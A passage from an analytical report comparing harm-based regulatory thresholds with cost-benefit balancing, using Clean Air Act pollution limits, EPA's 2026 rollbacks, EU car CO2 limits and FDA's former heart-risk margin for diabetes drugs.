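Scalia listed some of the provisions in which Congress had addressed cost. EPA could postpone the deadline for an existing plant if adequate controls were unavailable and the public needed the plant to keep running. The agency had to consider cost when it set emission standards for new plants and give carmakers time to develop the necessary technology.

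State plans probably matter more, because no single factory controls the air over a city and so none can meet an air quality standard alone. When the air exceeds the limit, the state writes a plan that sets out which sources must cut their emissions. It can spare a struggling steelworks and restrict lorries instead. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not reject a plan for being too expensive, but that a state may consider expense when it writes one. The standards are therefore closer to trigger thresholds than to prohibitive ones. Exceeding them leads to plans, tighter controls on large new factories and eventually penalties such as the loss of federal highway money, but doesn't automatically shut down any source of pollution.

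Congress has also repeatedly extended the deadlines for meeting these limits. It first expected cities to comply by the mid-1970s. In 1977 it gave them until 1982, or 1987 for the worst ozone and carbon monoxide problems, and in 1990 it gave Los Angeles another twenty years for ozone. A postponed deadline counts as softening, so the record is mixed even though the numerical limits have mostly tightened.

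### Choosing a number without mentioning cost

Scientists know of no safe level of fine particles, so a limit based only on health would be zero. The act doesn't specify what would justify a higher limit.

EPA's two most recent decisions show how much discretion this leaves. In 2020 the agency averaged the pollution levels reported in the main American studies, got 13.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and kept its existing limit of 12. In 2024, under a new administrator, it looked at the lowest level in the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it, at 9. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion, available as FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes both decisions. The evidence had improved in between, and EPA's scientific advisers, who had been divided in 2020, now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. But choosing between the average level and the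 lowest one also means deciding how much risk to accept, and an administrator worried about cost can make that choice without mentioning cost.

There are signs that cost has influenced EPA's ozone limit. In 1979 EPA relaxed the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million. It gave medical reasons, but White House economists had been pressing for a looser limit because of the cost. In 2011 President Obama openly cited the burden on a recovering economy when he told EPA to withdraw a planned tightening. EPA tightened the limit in 2015. If the medical reasons given in 1979 were sincere, EPA kept its harm threshold and changed only its estimate of harm. If they were a cover for cost, EPA softened the threshold while denying it. The public record is not enough to tell which is true.

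### Toxic air pollutants

The 1970 act had a separate section for rarer and more poisonous substances, such as asbestos and mercury. It required EPA to list them and limit emissions of each to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Over the next twenty years, EPA set limits for only seven.

The rule for toxic pollutants was worded almost the same as the one for common pollutants, but it left far fewer ways to take cost into account. The limits applied directly to factories, with no state plan in between. An existing plant had 90 days to comply, EPA could grant it up to two more years, and after that only the president could exempt it, on grounds of national security. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, an ample margin of safety seemed to require zero emissions, which could mean closing the plants. The simplest way for EPA to avoid this was not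 to list the substance. As a result, the rule had no practical effect on most toxic pollutants, even though it had not been repealed or softened.

The courts looked for a middle course in a dispute over vinyl chloride, a gas that manufacturers use to make PVC plastic and that causes a rare liver cancer. EPA had based its limit on what good equipment could achieve, and an environmental group sued when the agency abandoned a plan to tighten it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had to decide in two steps:

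1. It must find a "safe" level on health grounds alone. Safe does not mean free of risk, since people accept some risks in everyday life, such as driving.
2. It may then set the limit lower still to provide the ample margin, and at this step it may consider cost and feasibility.

Scalia later cited this ruling in a footnote as one of several in which the court had let EPA consider costs under less central parts of the act.

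The EPA put numbers on both steps in a 1989 rule on benzene, a carcinogen found in petrol and given off by refineries and chemical plants. The agency would presume a risk acceptable if the most exposed person, living beside the plant for 70 years, had no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from the benzene. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost into account.

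In 1990, after the benzene rule, Congress replaced the old system. It listed 189 toxic pollutants and told EPA to base its initial limits on technology. Existing plants had to match the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry. If the twelve cleanest of a hundred plants emit an average of 3 grams per tonne of product, the other 88 must get down to about 3 grams, regardless of cost. EPA may demand more only after considering cost. This technology-based standard does not weigh harm against benefit in each case, and is based on the assumption that the other plants can afford to do what some already do.

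Eight years after setting each standard, EPA must check the remaining risk. If the cancer risk for the most exposed person is above 1 in a million, EPA must consider a tighter limit, and 1 in 10,000 is still the presumed upper limit on acceptable risk. Congress thus stopped using a harm threshold to set the first limit but kept one to trigger consideration of a tighter limit. The change brought far more pollutants under control than the health-only rule had, so in this case people who cared about health had as much reason as industry to want the first limits set without the threshold.

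### When a court requires EPA to consider cost

The 1990 law treated power stations separately, requiring EPA to regulate their toxic emissions only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. It estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the measurable benefits of removing mercury and the other toxic pollutants were worth $4–6 million. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, which brought the total benefit to $37–90 billion.

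In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Scalia wrote that it was not rational "to impose billions of dollars in economic costs" for a few dollars in benefits. He did not decide whether the fine-particle benefits could count. He distinguished the case from his own 2001 opinion because Congress had told EPA to set air quality standards on health grounds, whereas "appropriate" was a broad word that naturally included cost. The mercury limits stayed in force while EPA considered the cost, and by then most power stations had already paid for the equipment.

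### Ninety per cent cleaner cars

Congress was bolder with cars than with factories. The 1970 act required a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year, and the same cut in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year. Legislators derived the figure from estimates of how clean city air needed to be, although no carmaker could meet it at the time.

EPA could delay the limits by one year, but in 1972 it refused. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), mainly because wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one. A wrong refusal might leave manufacturers unable to sell cars at all, while a wrongly granted delay would mean somewhat dirtier cars for a year. EPA then granted the delay, and further postponements followed, two of them from Congress. The 1977 amendments also relaxed the nitrogen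 oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original model year | Year it applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The nitrogen oxide limit now counts as kept, because new cars have to be far cleaner than the 1970 law demanded, but in 1980 it would have counted as softened. The catalytic converter, which turns most of the pollution into less harmful gases, made this improvement possible. Carmakers began fitting converters widely in 1975 to meet the interim limits. The original deadlines were not met, but they were probably part of the reason carmakers built converters so soon. Once converters were on the market, it was possible to meet the limits without giving up cars.

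### The European fleet limits

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells in a year. For 2025 the limit was 93.6 grams per kilometre across the industry, 15% below the 2021 level. It falls much further in 2030, and a 2023 law set it at zero from 2035.

The legal penalty for exceeding the 2035 limit is €95 for each gram over it, multiplied by the number of cars sold. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling a car that emits 120 grams by paying €11,400 per car. That would drive most petrol cars off the market, and people on both sides call the limit a ban, but in Weitzman's terms it is a quantity limit with a high price for exceeding it.

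In 2025, soon after tightening the limit, the EU softened it by letting manufacturers average their emissions over 2025, 2026 and 2027. Electric cars had sold more slowly than planned, and manufacturers had warned that they faced billions of euros in fines. A company with steady sales that is 6 grams per kilometre over the limit in the first year now avoids a fine if it is 3 grams under in each of the next two. In December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also proposed replacing the 100% cut for 2035 with a 90% cut. The remaining 10% is about 11 grams per kilometre, enough for roughly one car in eleven to emit 120 grams if the rest emit nothing. Manufacturers would have to make up for these emissions by using low-carbon European steel or by counting cleaner fuels. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national ministers in the Council to become law.

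Theory would predict that this limit is flexible, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that emitting a tonne in 2025 rather than 2027 makes little difference to the climate. Timing matters more for smog, because a cleaner year later doesn't help someone who has an asthma attack this summer. Weitzman's formula favours flexibility where harm rises gently with each extra unit of pollution, and over three years the harm from carbon dioxide rises about as gently as that from any pollutant.

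### EPA turns against its own particle limit

The fine-particle limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter has survived an attempt by EPA, which wrote it, to have it struck down. Industry groups and several states sued over the 2024 rule, and EPA at first defended it. After President Trump took office, EPA told the court that it planned to write a replacement. In November 2025, it instead asked the judges to strike the limit down. In the motion, which the lawyer Wright quotes, EPA "confesses error" and asks for a decision before February 2026, when it was due to designate the areas that exceed the limit.

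Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that a ruling in EPA's favour would have spared it from making a new rule. To make one, EPA would have had to defend a looser limit on health grounds. It instead told the court that its predecessors had skipped a required review and had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost.

The three judges unanimously refused in June 2026, relying on the 2001 ruling, which they wrote that EPA "tellingly fails to address". Companies had suggested, as a compromise, that EPA consider cost when deciding whether to revise a limit, but not when choosing the number. The judges saw that cost would still affect the limits this way. They did say that EPA may consider whether an area can realistically meet the limit "during enforcement, not when setting standards".

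EPA may benefit from losing the case. The judges held that it can revise a limit between the regular five-year reviews without a "thorough review", and a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) noted that the current administration can now do the same. EPA would still need to find that a looser limit protects health. Delaying the new limit's effects is easier, because the duties under it begin only once EPA has designated the polluted areas. Legal Planet's *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* (2026) lists slower enforcement and emergency exemptions among the ways the administration has weakened environmental rules without changing their text.

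### Health benefits without a dollar value

In January 2026 EPA issued limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which power stations use to make electricity. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles. For decades the agency had estimated how many deaths and illnesses such rules would prevent and the dollar value of preventing them, but it did not do so for this rule. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes EPA's argument that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision".

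The omitted figures can be large. The EPA under President Biden estimated that tightening the fine-particle limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday.

In its economic analysis of the turbine rule, EPA (2026) still gave dollar values for all of companies' costs and savings, but it reported pollution only in tons. Over the first eight years, stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million, and looser limits on a few large, efficient ones would save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel, for a net saving of about $34 million to $87 million. The yearly estimates for nitrogen oxides add up to anything from a fall of 765 tons to a rise of 220 tons, so the analysis doesn't show whether the rule would make the air cleaner.

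An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that leaving out a dollar figure does not mean ignoring health, and that the agency would bring the figures back once it had better models. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin also promised to keep considering lives saved. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* reports that the turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits.

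EPA has a point about uncertainty, since the number of deaths prevented by a small drop in pollution depends heavily on the model. A wide range would show that uncertainty, whereas a missing estimate is likely to be treated as zero when costs and benefits are compared. Economists at Resources for the Future warned that counting only industry's costs biases the analysis towards weaker rules. Environmental groups called the omission unlawful in a filing published by the Environmental Defense Fund.

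Without the benefit figures, the turbine analysis is still a balancing test, but it counts the cost in detail and leaves out most of the harm. That is nearly the opposite of a fixed harm threshold, which leaves out the cost. EPA was meanwhile arguing in the fine-particle case that it should have considered cost there too. The mercury rule shows how much the missing benefits could matter. Its estimated benefits were at least $37 billion a year, nearly all from fine particles. Without the fine-particle benefits, the rule would have appeared to return $6 million a year at a cost of $9.6 billion.

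### The greenhouse gas repeal

EPA's largest repeal removed limits that had taken cost into account from the start. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it makes an endangerment finding, which is a finding that the pollutant endangers health or welfare. This finding depends only on harm and works as a threshold for regulation, though not a numerical one. EPA considers cost afterwards, when it decides how strict to make the standards and how long manufacturers need to meet them. EPA made the finding for greenhouse gases in 2009 and based several rounds of vehicle standards on it.

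On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its main reason, given in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, is that it now reads the act as giving it no power to limit vehicle emissions to address global climate change. EPA also argued that the limits were futile, since ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperature, as Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* explains. The same argument would rule out limits on almost any source of a global pollutant, because almost every single source is small. In 2005 American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, more than all but a few countries.

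Cost was clearly part of the motive too. EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) found that EPA's 2024 analysis projected net benefits from the standards, while its 2026 analysis projected, in three of four scenarios, net benefits from repealing them. The later analysis left out the health effects of the other pollutants in vehicle exhaust. The Service cautioned that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

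Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and 22 states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April while the case was pending, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By mid-August the D.C. Circuit had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website that supports the repeal.

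In September EPA also repealed most of the carbon limits for power stations, including a requirement that some new gas plants capture their emissions. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and states and cities challenged it on 1 October (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). The government has made its own position harder to defend by arguing, in a Supreme Court case about whether the city of Boulder can sue oil companies, that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases (Chemnick, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*).

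The repeals are some evidence against the claim that thresholds fail because they leave out benefits. Within a few months, the same administration removed vehicle standards that were set with cost in mind and failed to remove a particle limit that was set without considering it. A defender of the claim could reply that the endangerment finding was also made without considering cost, or that the courts may still restore the vehicle standards. Even so, building cost into a rule evidently does not protect it from a government that opposes its purpose.

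### Why some limits lasted

The best evidence for the claim is the comparison between common and toxic pollutants. The same Congress wrote both rules in the same act, in similar words, for the same agency. For common pollutants, states could decide who paid to meet the health-only limits and deadlines could move, and those limits lasted. The rule for toxic pollutants applied directly to factories within months, and EPA hardly used it. This suggests that a limit set without considering benefits can last a long time if the rest of the law allows for them.

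The two groups of pollutants differ in other ways, however. Everyone in a city breathes the same smog, while the people most exposed to a toxic chemical may be a few hundred families who live beside one plant and have little political influence. EPA also had to set standards for the common pollutants by fixed dates, but could delay listing a toxic one.

The particle limit is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because a balancing test would approve it too if each dollar spent on meeting it produces anything close to $77 in health benefits. Its benefits almost certainly exceed its costs, so the fact that it has survived doesn't show that a country will keep a limit that does more harm than good.

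The limit is still 9 and not 12 because the D.C. Circuit did not grant EPA's request, which would have removed the limit in 2026 without a vote or a new rule. But the judges were only enforcing what Congress wrote, and Congress could have changed that wording at any time since 1970. It may have left the wording alone because most members approve of the standards, or only because any law is hard to amend once it has passed. That difficulty cannot be the full explanation, since Congress did rewrite the section on toxic pollutants in 1990.

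Lobbying is the hardest explanation to exclude, because companies lobby hardest against the limits that cost them most, and in most of the cases where benefits were large, somebody was paid to point them out. Carmakers won delays in Washington in the 1970s and in Brussels in 2025. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose coalition had challenged the particle limit, supported EPA's motion to scrap it and lost, so powerful opposition does not always defeat a limit.

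## Drug approval before and after a numeric heart-risk limit

A law can protect people from a steelworks' smoke without weighing the value of the steel, because most people who breathe the smoke don't share in the profits. A drug, however, harms and helps the same patients, and FDA normally uses a balancing test to decide whether to approve it. From December 2008 to March 2020, FDA also asked makers of type 2 diabetes drugs to meet a numeric limit on heart risk, so we can compare a fixed threshold with a balancing test within one agency.

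### How FDA weighs a drug

A company must show in controlled trials that its drug works. FDA's reviewers then weigh, without a formula, how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, how much the new drug helps, and how far doctors can reduce its harms. A risk of liver damage that would rule out a hay fever remedy may be acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer.

FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its makers suspended sales because patients had developed a rare brain infection that usually kills or disables. Investigators confirmed three cases, two of them fatal, among about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials, or roughly one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. But natalizumab had cut relapses by about two thirds compared with a placebo, and patients asked FDA to bring it back. The agency allowed sales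 to resume in June 2006, under a programme that registers every patient, prescriber and infusion centre.

In 2006, the FDA knew more about the harm from natalizumab than when it first approved the drug, but it still judged that the benefit outweighed the harm for some patients. A fixed limit of, for example, one death per 10,000 patients would have kept the drug off the market.

### The rosiglitazone analysis

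FDA approves most diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves if it stays high for years. But heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and a drug could lower their blood sugar while harming their hearts. In its briefing for a meeting of outside advisers, FDA (2018) listed past warnings of this, including a 1970 trial in which patients on tolbutamide died of heart disease at about two and a half times the rate of those on diet alone. It also listed trials of muraglitazar, an experimental drug, in which 1.47% of patients who took it died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of the other patients.

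FDA changed its rules because of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug it had approved in 1999. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. The trials included 28,000 patients and mostly lasted six to twelve months, according to a summary by the journal NEJM. About 0.6% of the patients had a heart attack, so a 43% increase would mean two or three more per 1,000 patients. Nissen and Wolski also questioned whether FDA was approving diabetes drugs on the right evidence.

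Many researchers criticised the analysis. One of them, J. Rick Turner, recalled in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (2020) that he told FDA's advisers in July 2007 it was too badly done to be given any weight. The advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep rosiglitazone on the market. A year later, FDA asked a committee how it should test new diabetes drugs for heart risk. By then, another trial had found more deaths among patients whose blood sugar was lowered very aggressively (257) than among those given standard treatment (203). FDA issued its numeric limit that December.

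### The 1.8 and 1.3 margins

The limit applied to a *risk ratio*, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those not on it. If 66 in 1,000 patients on the drug and 60 in 1,000 of the others have one of these events, the ratio is 1.1.

A trial can only estimate the ratio, because chance also affects who has a heart attack. Statisticians report a *95% confidence interval*, which is roughly the range of true ratios consistent with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. For heart attacks on rosiglitazone, the interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were consistent with an increase of anywhere from 3% to 98%.

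FDA based its limit on the upper end of the interval:

| Upper end of the interval before approval | What FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | The company should gather more evidence before applying |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA could approve the drug if its benefits outweighed its risks, but the company would generally have to run another trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | FDA could approve the drug on the same condition, generally without another heart trial |

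The 1.8 margin worked as a prohibitive threshold, although FDA guidance is formally only a recommendation. A drug that failed at 1.8 could not make up for it by lowering blood sugar unusually well. Before approval, the 1.3 margin was a trigger threshold for a further trial. Drugs still had to pass the balancing test as well.

Most of the 2008 advisers had thought an upper end of 1.2 to 1.4 was reasonable. FDA presumably chose a looser pre-approval margin so that patients wouldn't have to wait years for a very large trial. If so, FDA weighed the offsetting benefit when it chose the number, as regulators did when they set the European noise limit.

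Because the limit applied to the upper end of the confidence interval, a harmless drug could fail for lack of evidence. Before 2008, companies recorded few heart events in their diabetes trials. FDA counted 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. If 40 events were split equally between two groups of the same size, the best estimate would be 1.0, meaning no added risk, but the upper end would be about 1.86. With 18 events, it would be about 2.5. Takeda had applied for approval of alogliptin before FDA finished the guidance. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that FDA indicated in 2009 that it might refuse approval because there was too little evidence on heart risk. The drug reached the American market in 2013.

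### How many heart events a trial needs

The number of events a company needs follows from the margin. Suppose that a trial splits patients equally between the drug and a placebo and records *n* events in total. The natural logarithm of the estimated ratio then has a standard error, a measure of how much it varies by chance, of about 2/√*n*. The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so the drug passes if

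ln(estimate) + 1.96 × 2/√*n* < ln(margin)

If the drug truly has no effect on the heart, the logarithm of the estimate varies around zero, and in nine trials out of ten it will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero. A company that wants a 90% chance of passing therefore needs

*n* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

This gives about 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and about 611 for a margin of 1.3. Companies planned their trials around similar numbers. Novo Nordisk designed its pre-approval trial of semaglutide to record at least 122 events. According to *DEVOTE 3*, the company's trial of insulin degludec, which had to meet the stricter margin of 1.3, was to continue until at least 633 events had occurred.

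The number of patients a trial needs depends on how ill they are. In the heart trial of saxagliptin, 16,492 patients had 1,222 events over a median of 2.1 years, or about 3.5 events per 100 patients a year. At that rate, a trial needs about 17,000 patient-years to record 611 events, for example 5,800 patients followed for three years. If the patients were healthier and had one event per 100 a year, it would need about 61,000 patient-years. Companies therefore recruited people who already had heart disease, and the FDA's advisers later worried that the results might not apply to everyone else.

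The Hospitalist reports that companies needed about 250 patient-years of experience with a new diabetes drug before the guidance and more than sixty times as much after it. One heart trial could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The looser margin allowed faster approval but made the test weak. If a drug truly raised heart risk by 30%, a trial with 122 events would have about a 44% chance of putting the upper end of the confidence interval below 1.8. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, the chance of passing drops to 2.5%. The later trial therefore provided most of the protection, but patients were already taking the drug by then.

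### What the trials found

By October 2018, companies had finished heart trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None showed an increase in the events FDA had set out to limit.

Some diabetes drugs turned out to protect the heart. In the liraglutide trial, 13.0% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 14.9% on placebo, according to *Current Perspectives on GLP-1 Agonists in Contemporary Clinical Practice*. Heart disease killed 4.7% of patients on the drug and 6.0% on placebo. FDA had designed the limit to find harm, and nobody had required companies to look for such a benefit. In December 2016, FDA approved empagliflozin for preventing deaths from heart disease, the first diabetes drug it approved for that purpose.

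Saxagliptin met the limit easily, with a risk ratio of 1.00. But 3.5% of patients who took it were hospitalized for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, compared with 2.8% on placebo. That is seven extra patients per 1,000 in about two years. The limit did not cover them because it did not require companies to count heart failure. FDA had reason to expect this kind of harm, because a year before the guidance, *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007) had reported that heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone.

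Canagliflozin reduced heart events, with a risk ratio of 0.86, but its trials also found about twice as many amputations, 6.3 per 1,000 patients a year compared with 3.4 in the control group. Here too, the heart-risk ratio was a poor proxy for the harm a patient might suffer. The trials were still useful for finding other harms because they were large and long. The much smaller trials that companies ran before 2008 would probably have missed both the heart benefit and the amputations.

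The limit delayed US approval of insulin degludec, a safe drug, by two and a half years, although patients could use other insulins in the meantime. FDA's advisers voted 8 to 4 for approval in 2012, but they unanimously wanted a heart trial as well. In February 2013 FDA refused to approve the drug until it saw results from that trial (*FDA Wants Cardiovascular Safety Data Before Approving Insulin Degludec*, NEJM, 2013). It approved the drug in September 2015 on interim results, according to Pipeline Review. The trial's final hazard ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.06 (*Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*).

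Passing the limit did not guarantee approval, because FDA also weighed a drug's benefits against its risks. ITCA 650, a small pump that sits under the skin and releases a diabetes drug, had a heart trial of just over 4,000 patients designed to test it against the 1.8 limit. It passed, with a heart-risk ratio of 1.21 and a confidence interval whose upper end was 1.63. But in 2023 FDA's advisers voted 19 to 0 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, which included kidney damage.

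### Why FDA withdrew the limit

In October 2018 FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even if nothing in its earlier trials had suggested one. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), the committee agreed that the guidance had been good for patients and doctors but needed changing. Many members preferred a single margin of about 1.5 before approval. Meeting that margin would take about 256 events by the formula above.

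Steven Nissen, who had warned about rosiglitazone, wanted to keep large randomised trials. Drug companies argued that the trials had become too expensive and stifled innovation, according to AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes*.

FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. The reason it gave in its Federal Register notice was that no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events, and some had found a reduced risk. Turner wrote that FDA had called the limit's recommendations "outdated", but FDA used that word in the notice to describe a separate draft from February 2008.

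The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), gives numbers for the amount of evidence but sets no numeric limit on harm. Late-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. They should include at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with heart or artery disease and 600 over 65. If a drug shows signs of a particular danger, FDA may still ask the company to rule out a meaningful degree of risk.

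More than six years later, the replacement is still a draft, and FDA's website marks it "Not for implementation". Neither the agency's February 2026 list of planned guidance nor the four topics it added in July cover testing the safety of new diabetes drugs, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

Companies still run heart trials when they expect to gain from them. Eli Lilly compared its diabetes drug Mounjaro with a drug already known to protect the heart in a trial of 13,299 people, and in August 2026 FDA approved Mounjaro for reducing heart risk (Smith, 2026, *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*). A company that suspects its drug is bad for the heart has no such reason to pay for a trial.

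### Did the limit fail?

Critics can make a good case against the limit. It delayed at least one safe insulin and missed the harms that the trials did find, and no completed trial had found a drug that exceeded it. The concern about rosiglitazone that had prompted the limit also faded. FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013, after researchers re-examined a large trial, and removed the rest in 2015. The limit stayed in force for more than four years after that.

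The other reading is that the limit was no longer needed because it had answered the question FDA asked in 2008. On this view the drugs' clean record is a success, since doctors now have evidence on these drugs' heart risk that nobody had for rosiglitazone. The record may also leave out some dangerous drugs that companies dropped early because they knew the drugs would have to pass the test.

The second reading fits FDA's decision better. FDA repealed the limit because its estimate of the harm had fallen, not because it had decided to accept more heart attacks in return for better control of blood sugar. The history therefore fits the prediction that regulators will relax a threshold once new evidence removes the fear behind it. It gives little support to the claim that thresholds fail because they leave out benefits.

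Cost was probably another reason FDA stopped asking for heart trials. Eight clean results do not prove that the ninth drug is safe, and most of the 2018 advisers thought that each drug should be judged on its own. If the eight drugs were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, their results would be compatible with as many as 31% of such drugs being harmful. FDA would have had little reason to stop if the trials had been cheap. Each reassuring result lowered the expected value of the next trial while its price stayed the same, so FDA was probably weighing the costs and benefits of testing rather than those of the drug.

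FDA's legal position may also have weakened. A 2007 law lets it require a trial after approval when there are signs of a serious risk. For diabetes drugs, FDA pointed to signs of heart risk with "some medications" for the disease, as quoted in Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). After a decade of clean trials, that rationale was harder to apply to every new drug.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

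The limit clearly produced more evidence. The three drugs' original trials recorded 40, 38 and 18 heart events, and the trials that followed the guidance recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. Nothing else in those years could plausibly explain a thirtyfold increase for the same drugs, so this comparison hardly needs a control group.

It is much harder to tell whether the limit discouraged new drugs. BioCentury's *CVOT damage in diabetes* argued that development had clearly slowed since 2008. But the 2007 law also made companies publish their trial results, and *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee et al., 2024) found that companies then suspended more drug projects and started fewer, mainly because they learned from one another's failures. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2008 can't separate the limit's effect from those of the publication requirement and the financial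 crisis, which came at the same time.

The rate at which diabetes drugs entered mid-stage trials fell by about 31% relative to drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions, a comparison that removes the causes that affected both groups. More of the remaining diabetes drugs worked in new ways, however. The limit probably did reduce the development of diabetes drugs, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the rosiglitazone scandal, which might have deterred investors even if FDA had done nothing. The number of missing drugs also doesn't show how many of them would have helped anyone.

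### Limits on cancer-causing impurities

FDA also sets numeric limits on impurities that may cause cancer, and these have been much less controversial. An impurity is a by-product of manufacturing or storage that does nothing for the patient, so patients lose no benefit from a limit as long as the manufacturer can make the same drug without the impurity.

Unlike the Delaney Clause's limit for food additives, these limits are above zero. For most impurities that damage DNA, international guidelines allow 1.5 micrograms a day, an amount that should cause at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people who take it for life. Nitrosamines are more potent, so they need lower limits. For one of them, NDMA, regulators start from the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the laboratory animals, 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divide it by 50,000 to reduce the risk from one in two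 to one in 100,000, then multiply by a body weight of 50 kilograms to get a limit of 96 nanograms a day.

The guidelines had exceptions from the beginning. They allow more of most impurities in drugs that people take only briefly, and they are less strict about drugs for advanced cancer because those patients face more urgent dangers. Benefits therefore affect the limits, which vary with the kind of drug.

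In 2020, FDA enforced the NDMA limit on another diabetes drug, asking five companies to recall extended-release metformin tablets that exceeded it. Other manufacturers' tablets were within the limit, so patients could switch.

Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, was harder to replace. In 2021, tests found a nitrosamine in the tablets at levels above FDA's limit of 37 nanograms a day. Pfizer was then the only company selling the drug in the United States, and it had begun to recall batches. To avoid a shortage, FDA said it would accept up to 185 nanograms a day, five times the limit, until manufacturers could reduce the impurity.

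The impurity added very little risk. If risk rises in proportion to dose, taking 185 nanograms of it a day for life would cause about five cancers per 100,000 people. A normal course of varenicline lasts 12 weeks, which lowers the risk to about one in six million. Smoking is far more dangerous, so enforcing the original limit would almost certainly have led to more deaths. The impurity had no benefit of its own, but for a few months nobody could supply enough of the drug without it.

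## Counts of past decisions and experiments on expert judgement

FDA's decision on varenicline left a record because the agency had to explain why it was relaxing its own limit. Most of the cases so far are unusual in some similar way. A few economists and risk analysts have tried to avoid this problem by collecting many decisions of one kind, including routine ones, and looking for the level of risk or cost at which regulators acted.

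### 132 decisions on cancer risks

In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 decisions by US federal agencies on substances that might cause cancer. For each decision, they recorded the agency's estimate, before it regulated, of the most exposed person's lifetime risk of developing cancer. Where they could, they also recorded how many cases the agency expected in the whole exposed population. These estimates were upper limits. For saccharin, they listed 1,200 deaths a year, although FDA thought the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1,200. Travis and colleagues took such numbers at face value because officials had nothing better when they made their decisions.

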